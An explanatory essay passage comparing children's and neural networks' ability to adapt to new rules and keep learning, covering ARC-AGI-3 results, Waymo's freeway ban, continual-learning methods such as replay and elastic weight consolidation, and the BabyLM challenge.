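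Whether training produces anything like this depends on how much the tasks vary. Suppose every training task involves tripling. The formula 3x₂ then has a loss of zero, so a network can do perfectly without using the example. Suppose instead that half the tasks involve tripling and half involve multiplying by five. A formula that ignores the example can do no better than multiply by four. For the number 4 it gives 16, when the right answer is 12 or 20, so its squared error is always 16. Using the example reduces the error to zero. With enough different rules, a network can get a low loss only by working out the current rule each time, so it learns to adjust. This is why Lake and Baroni kept changing the meanings of their invented words.

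Ordinary text probably provides some of the same practice. Rex may be a dog in one story and a king in the next, so a model predicting the next word has to use the text that came before it.

The type of variation matters too. If Breakout's paddle appeared at many heights during training, a network might learn to play well at any height without having to detect the current one. If the left and right buttons were sometimes swapped, it would have to work out at the start of each game which button did what, which would give it practice in adjusting.

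### Losing at poker on purpose

Someone who has always tried to win at poker can lose on purpose at the first attempt. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a network that could do the same. It first converts a task into a list of numbers, z, either from examples of play or from a description in words. The list then sets the weights of a smaller network that actually plays the game. To switch to losing, the system transforms the list:

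z(lose at poker) = M(z(win at poker))

It works out the transformation M from winning and losing versions of other games. This resembles the formula above, except that the examples are whole tasks and the answer is a new task.

Lampinen and McClelland created 40 tasks from five simple card games, each with eight variations. They trained the network on 36 and withheld the four in which the aim was to lose at poker. On its first attempt at losing, the network's bets earned 85% of what perfect bets would have earned. People who played a version of the same game averaged 64% both when trying to win and when trying to lose. The network had been close to perfect when trying to win, so only its play got worse after the switch.

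Another experiment compared this method with describing the new task. An agent moved around a small grid containing objects of two colours. Whenever red and blue objects appeared together in training, red ones earned a reward and blue ones a penalty. The test reversed these values. The best possible score is 100%, and a negative score means the agent mostly collected penalties.

| How the agent switched | Picking objects up | Pushing objects off the edge |
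|---|---|---|
| Description of the new task only | −93% | −80% |
| Transformation, described in words | 69% | 75% |
| Transformation, learned from examples | 88% | 72% |

An agent with only the description kept going for the red objects, rather like the three-year-olds who could state the new sorting rule but kept using the old one. It had learned the same 18 tasks as the other agents, including tasks that reversed the good and bad colours for all the other pairs, so joint training on related tasks wasn't enough. Extra training on the transformations didn't significantly help when the agent still worked from the description alone. It had to apply the transformation when the new task began.

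The network adjusted partly because the researchers chose which tasks to pair as winning and losing versions. Lampinen and McClelland count this as an important limitation. In a third experiment, on recognising coloured shapes, most of the new tasks closely resembled trained ones, and the description alone worked about as well as the transformation. That may help to explain why large language models can follow many unusual instructions without any special mechanism. Because their training text is so varied, fewer instructions are very different from everything they have learned.

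### Seeing a change, stating the rule and applying it

A new rule can also come from a picture. In *KiVA* (2024), by Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, a test might show two toys becoming three. The test-taker then answers what kind of thing changed (the number), how it changed (one more), and which of three pictures shows the same change to a different object. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on the first question and 33% on each of the others. Other items change an object's colour or size, rotate it, or mirror it.

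The researchers tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models. The models were good at the first question, and three of them beat the children at recognising that a colour had changed or that an object had rotated. The models did worse at stating exactly what the change was, and worse again at choosing the picture. The children were well above chance on all three questions. GPT-o1, the best of the models, scored below the children on reflections and changes of number.

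Misreading the first change explains only some of these errors. In a further test with number, rotation and reflection, Yiu and colleagues told the models the correct rule, and the models still often chose the wrong picture. They had the rule and could see the new object, but may have failed to combine the two. Or they may be weak at one specific skill, such as imagining an unfamiliar object in a mirror. Putting two solved examples in the input didn't help, so in-context learning doesn't work for every task.

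The comparison slightly overstates the children's ability, because Yiu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a practice item three times. They also gave ten children a harder version, with changes such as doubling the number of objects. None of those children did better than chance, although adults were nearly perfect.

The test used a version of GPT-o1 from December 2024. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better on KiVA, judging by the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

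### Games without instructions

Unlike in KiVA, players of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, have to work out what the task is as well as how to do it. The test consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. A model is given the instructions "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and an explanation of how to submit a move. It isn't told what the keys do, which shapes are obstacles or what counts as winning.

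An imaginary game shows what this requires. The player presses a key, and a blue square moves up. It stops at a grey line, so the line is probably a wall. When the square touches a yellow shape, a gap opens in the wall, and the level ends once the square goes through. The next level has two yellow shapes, and touching the second closes the gap again. The player has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route, then revise all of this when something unexpected happens.

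*ARC-AGI-3* avoids letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys and flowers so that general knowledge helps as little as possible. Every game has several mechanisms, and later levels combine those introduced earlier, so the games also test new combinations of recently learned parts.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions in a good human attempt, h, with the number the model took, a:

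level score = (h / a)²

Scores are capped for models that are much faster than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%. A model that finished the easy first level of every game, but took three times as many actions as a person, would score only about 0.7%, so the leading models may have finished some first levels inefficiently and then got stuck.

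The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the 25 public games.

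The leading models improved very quickly after July. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its reasoning.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
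| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). The other two November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't label the setup. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so its 97.7% almost certainly comes from the adapted one.

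Most networks still can't do this. The same table lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the player infers a rule from worked examples, and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Unless the setup lowered its ARC-AGI-3 score, Inkling can apparently learn from examples it is given but can't find things out by acting.

### What the setup contributes

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. It found that the software connecting the model to the game deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

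Losing earlier reasoning and old material is a serious handicap for a network with fixed weights, because anything it finds out about a game exists only in its input. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

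Some setups give a model much more than a memory. The foundation tested one from Duke University whose makers had supplied part of the solution, in the form of strategies designed with a few public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out setups of this kind but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

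ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. Its analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the standard setup treats all companies' models alike and lets each model decide what to write down. It is reasonable to test that decision, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap suggests that it often leaves out something it will need. But the adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with a toddler, since a child's thoughts aren't erased between moves.

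With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. On the standard setup, Astra wrote its notes on each game in a kind of algebra, with short codes for the objects, their positions and the moves still to make. The network devised these symbols itself, whereas Marcus argued that networks would need help from programs that manipulate symbols.

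The run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a network can't adjust to a situation it hasn't met. They would be weaker evidence if the companies had trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had told it the numbering. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such training harder, but outsiders can't check what the companies did. Even with such training, the models still had to discover the rules of each new game, as Lake and Baroni's network had to work out each new language.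 But it would be unclear how far the ability extends beyond puzzle games, whose rules never change partway through and whose goals are always definite.

### A closed freeway

Road works change a driver's surroundings without anyone telling the driver in words. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars' driving software relies heavily on neural networks. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo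 then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) also reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

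Both things can be true, because an average says little about rare situations. Suppose that construction closures account for one mile in a thousand, that people crash there as often as anywhere else, and that Waymo's cars crash there ten times as often as people do. If the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes on all other miles, their overall rate compared with people's is

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.19

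or 81% fewer. A severe weakness in closures would lower the headline figure by a single point.

The news reports don't show what went wrong inside the cars. The cars may have failed to recognise the cones and signs, which would be a weakness in one part of the system, or recognised them and carried on as if the lane were open. The situation in the police video is more like an ARC-AGI-3 game, because a driver has to infer from the way the patrol cars are moving that nobody is allowed to pass. A human driver can usually do that the first time, and a mistake would do far more harm there than in a puzzle game.

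Three cars went into the same closure. Whichever was first, its mistake didn't keep the others out.

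## Do networks keep learning from experience as children do?

The first car's mistake would help the next car only if the lesson were kept after the trip, either as a change to the cars' weights or as a record that their software uses later. A child who touches a hot stove remembers the lesson without anyone having to arrange it. Most AI systems in use today can adjust within a session through in-context learning, but they don't carry what they learned into the next session unless someone has set up a way to do so.

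### Long inputs, notes and retraining

Suppose you tell an agent that the dog in your photographs is called Rex. The simplest way to keep the name is never to clear the agent's input. That preserves everything word for word, including details that nobody knew would matter. But the input has a maximum length, and once it is full, the software has to delete or summarise something. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) adds that models can't use very long inputs effectively, so teaching them skill after skill this way doesn't scale.

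The software can also save notes outside the model and put the relevant ones into the input of a later session. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) mentions two agents, Reflexion and ExpeL, that improve through written feedback, records of past attempts or lessons drawn from them, with no change to their weights. Notes last as long as the file does, and a user can read, correct or delete them. But they contain only what someone or something wrote down, and it is much harder to write down how to pull a sticking drawer than to record that it sticks. Notes also help only if the software finds the right one when it is needed.

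Retraining can preserve that sort of skill because it changes the weights, and every copy of the model benefits. But the model learns nothing lasting between rounds of training, and the experience has to reach the developer first, which many users wouldn't want. Further training can also damage old skills. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting* cites recent studies in which language models forgot earlier material after standard kinds of further training, including training on new text, instructions and human preferences.

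### Replaying, protecting and adding

The oldest remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight model, keeping task A's example while training on task B leads to (3,−1), the solution that works for both tasks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes replay as simple, widely used and often still effective. For example, developers made a Japanese language model by training Meta's LLaMA 2 further on a mixture of Japanese and English. Replay requires keeping the old examples and using more computation to train on them again. If the old examples are unavailable, a network can sometimes generate imitations to train on.

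Another approach protects the weights that old tasks depend on. Engineers can lock those weights completely, or they can make them harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published the best-known method of the second kind, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. While the network learns task B, training minimises

loss = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B(w) is the ordinary loss on the new task. wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and wᵢ* is its value when training on the old task ended, so the squared bracket grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the network's answers on the old task are to that weight. To calculate it, engineers take the derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, square it and average over the old examples. If Fᵢ is zero, the weight can move without penalty. Σ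 adds the penalties for all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Once engineers have F and the old weights, they no longer need the old examples.

After the two-weight model trains on task A, its weights are (1,1), and both have F = 1 because both inputs are 1. Training on task B with λ = 2 then moves the weights to (2,1). The model now outputs 3 on task A, where the target is 2, and 2 on task B, where the target is 3. Without the penalty, it would have output 4 and 3. The penalty therefore halved the forgetting, but the model learned only half of the new task. It missed (3,−1), which fits both tasks, because the penalty treats each weight separately and so penalizes lowering w₂ even though that would cancel out the rise in w₁.

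Now suppose the old task had input (0,1) and target 2, which gives weights (0,2), and the new task has input (1,1) and target 3. Ordinary training raises both weights by a half, which makes the old answer wrong. With elastic weight consolidation, F is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so training puts the whole change into the first weight. The weights end at (1,2), which gives the right answer on both tasks. The method works best when the network has weights that earlier tasks don't need.

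Engineers can also leave the old network unchanged and add new parts for each task, as when the two-weight model gained a third input. New learning then can't overwrite the old weights. But the system grows with every task, and it may need a way to choose which parts to use. Old skills also can't benefit from later learning if the parts they use never change.

### A programme for lifelong learning

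*Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), from the US military's research agency DARPA, announced a four-year programme called Lifelong Learning Machines, which aimed to build systems that learn during use "much the way children and other biological systems do". One example was a driverless car that becomes safer by learning from accidents and blind spots. The programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, complained that engineers had to take a system out of service and retrain it whenever they wanted it to handle a new kind of situation. One part of the programme was to build systems that keep learning within limits they can't override, and another was to study how living things learn and whether machines could use the same principles.

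Communications of the ACM's *Lifelong Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* lists the programme's five "pillars": updating memory without catastrophic forgetting, recombining old knowledge, adjusting to context, trying out new behaviour through internal play and simulation, and safety. The first three match complaints in premise 2, so the programme treated those complaints as parts of one problem.

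The article also describes a method from Uber that Siegelmann considered a promising step. Each connection has a fixed part and a part that changes during use:

effective weight = w + αH

Ordinary training sets w and α. H is a running average of the product of the two connected units' activity, so it rises when they are active together. If w is 0.5, α is 0.2 and H rises from 0 to 1, the connection strengthens from 0.5 to 0.7 without further training. If α is 0, the connection stays at 0.5. Networks built this way adapted quickly in small tests such as exploring a maze. Siegelmann predicted that within a few years people would no longer consider much of the AI of the time to be AI unless it had lifelong learning. Most of the AI in use in 2026 still has fixed weights, and people still call it AI.

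### Twenty facts in a row

A simple test of continual learning is to teach a language model one fact after another. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and trained a 4-billion-weight model on twenty of them, one at a time. They then asked new questions about the first nineteen, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

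After training on one statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, the model got 1% of these questions right. It got 46% right after training on 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. A toddler whose vocabulary is growing quickly learns twenty words in three or four days. Learning a word is not quite the same as learning a fact about an imaginary metal, but parents would worry about a child who could use fewer than half of the words she learned last week.

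O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples help because they fix each fact more firmly initially. They taught one fact, then ten more, and changed the teaching method for each stage separately.

| How they taught the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the network retained the earlier facts depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught it the later ones. Drilling a single sentence may push the weights towards producing that sentence whatever the question, but the experiment doesn't establish why the teaching method mattered.

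Forgotten facts also left traces, as the old sums did in Hetherington and Seidenberg's network. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, yet the fact's log-probability typically kept 69% of its increase from training. Some knowledge that seems lost may therefore still be in the model, even though the model can no longer use it.

Adding weights helped less than the two-weight example suggests. O'Neill and colleagues gave each fact its own small set of new weights, froze the earlier sets, and penalised overlap between the inputs the sets responded to. On harder questions about old facts, the model scored 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. In the two-weight model, the third input was zero on the old tasks, so the new weight had no effect on them. In O'Neill and colleagues' model, all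 the added sets stayed active for every question, so a new set could still make an old answer wrong.

They also tried to train the content of notes into the model's weights. They gave one copy of the model the fact in its input and trained a second copy, without the fact, to give the same answers. This preserved between 13% and 31%. Putting the fact into the original model's input gave 91%, but the marking was more lenient, so the gap between notes and weights is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

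### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model with 8 billion weights. To measure forgetting, it uses

backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)

taken over every task except the last. A model that scored 80% after learning a task and 50% at the end would contribute −30 points. A positive value would mean that later learning had improved older skills.

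In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then to answer questions about biology, with 500 examples of each. A method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It improved performance on finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. So a model can forget even if its weights never change. *DYNA* (2026) argues that storing new information outside a model protects it from catastrophic forgetting. This is true of what the weights contain, but rewriting the stored text can cause a similar loss. However, an engineer can restore an old file of instructions.

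SDFT, which penalises answers during training that differ from those of an earlier copy of the model, retained the most earlier learning. It was the only method whose final scores on all three subjects matched or exceeded the original model's.

A second experiment required the model to replace outdated facts. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on facts that had changed. They also tested whether it retained facts that had not changed. The scores run from 0 to 1.

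| Method | What it changes | Facts that changed | Facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | instructions | highest score, 0.24 after the last update | fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| SDFT | weights, with an earlier copy as teacher | struggled to update | fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| GRPO | weights, through rewards | 0.016 above the original model on average | no matching decline |
| Cartridges | a small added part | slightly below the original model on average | largely preserved |

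No method did well at everything. SDFT, the best method for collecting skills, did badly at updating beliefs because it pulled the model towards its old beliefs and corrupted others. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled the updates best without obvious harm, but its average gain was tiny. When the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where the right answers are noisy, GRPO got worse, while SDFT rose from near 50% to about 62% on future years.

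In the experiment closest to everyday use, an agent attempted chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to a message. Giving a larger model a file of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%. On ten-step chains, the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

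### New methods or better engineering?

Siegelmann thought that learning from experience required a new way of computing, and these results give her some support. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that rewriting the input is not enough for most kinds of change. Each method that alters the weights also failed somewhere, and O'Neill and colleagues' best one left the model unable to answer most questions about nineteen short facts. If Lampinen and colleagues are right about latent learning, even a fact that survives in the weights may be usable only for the kind of task in which the model learned it, and more computing would not obviously fix that.

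The case for engineering is that developers can combine methods. They can keep notes for facts, replay old examples when they retrain, and test each new version before releasing it. A computer can store exact copies of old examples, which no child can do. Saving more of a model's reasoning can also help a great deal, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments on weights used small models and little or no replay, so they may make the problem look worse than it is for a large company.

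For anything that fits into a sentence, such as the dog's name, the engineers' argument seems stronger. Skills are harder. A household robot that learns to open a sticking drawer would have to change its own weights after a few attempts, with nobody there to check that it could still carry a glass. Sending the recordings to a developer for the next round of training might work, but the family would have to wait until then for the robot to learn the skill. The 2026 results give little reason to expect current methods to make such changes quickly and safely.

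### Sixty-one hours with one child

Children also need less experience than most networks. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a network could learn from part of one child's life. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking hours, containing 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks, mostly addressed to him.

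One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, v, and another turned each remark into a list, u. Training made the lists similar when a frame and a remark occurred together. For each frame, it minimised

loss = −log [exp(v·u/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ/τ)]

where v·u measures how similar the frame is to its own remark, the uⱼ are all the remarks in the current batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. If the values of v·u/τ for three remarks are 2, 0 and 0, with the right one first, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss 0.24. If all three are equal, the loss is 1.10. Nobody told the network which object a word referred to.

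In the test, the network had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures from the child's videos. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Training | Score on 22 kinds of thing |
|---|---|
| The child's frames and remarks | 61.6% |
| The same, with remarks shuffled among frames | 26.7% |
| CLIP, with 400 million captioned pictures from the web | 66.7% |

The shuffled version shows that the network learned from which sights and words occurred together. Some of these pairings were misleading, such as when the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Children understand about 300 words by 18 to 24 months, and they have little trouble recognizing a picture of a ball on a blank page.

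The network's training also resembled a child's experience less closely than the recordings did. The image network first learned from the video alone, and most of its weights then stayed fixed while the system learned to match words to pictures. When the researchers skipped this first stage, the score was 58.3%, so training the image network separately did not lower the score. The system went through the same still frames many times and never acted on anything. The experiment shows that simple learning can extract word meanings from a mixed stream of sights and words, but it doesn't test whether a network can learn from that stream in the order a child experiences it.

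Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children. The best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 categories. The lowest score came from training on video of the child whose parents often talked to each other about something out of view. For the original child, about 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the first test from 56.9% to 63.2%, using the same automatic transcription. This gain is modest, although CLIP's score suggests that the test leaves little room for improvement. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, gained 2.6 points on a 15-category version by building in a tendency to pick out objects first.

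### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, addresses a similar question about text. Contestants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, while large models learn from trillions. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. The smaller limit therefore suits a two-year-old, who has heard roughly 4 to 14 million words, but a child would need at least 14 years to hear 100 million.

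The limits are looser than they sound because models may read the text repeatedly. In an example from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a thousand-word article read ten times counts as a thousand words of text but ten thousand words of exposure. The 2026 rules allow ten times as much exposure as text. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that a child hears each remark once. They also point out that some winning models learned from very little speech to children, and that making the text more childlike has had mixed effects.

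Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report the latest complete results in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. These are the best average scores on the language tests, including those of the organisers' comparison models.

| Training data | Best average |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 million words | 58.3 |
| Up to 100 million words | 63.0 |
| Up to 100 million words, about half paired with pictures | 55.8 |

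Some models were nearly as good as one with 70 billion weights at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All fell short of people on broader tests of understanding, and on everyday knowledge of the world they scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding pictures didn't make up for the shortage of text. However, the models trained with pictures also had a different design and less plain text, and the organisers suspect the contest's rules held them back.

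Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 contest would add Dutch and Chinese. On 6 May, while the contest was still running, the best English grammar score in the multilingual track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on a child-sized amount of text generally remain below human level on grammar. Wilcox (2025) takes the more favourable view that the first contest showed models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Lake told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways.

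Networks may need large amounts of text to develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the small models by giving them instructions this way, but found that training on so little text doesn't produce robust in-context learning. They cite research in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion words and word fragments. At the rate children hear speech, that would take more than two centuries. Other kinds of training might require less text, since Lake and Baroni's small transformer learned to work out new word meanings from short artificial tasks. But a large language model that picks up a rule from a few examples is using an ability it acquired from far more language than any child will ever hear.
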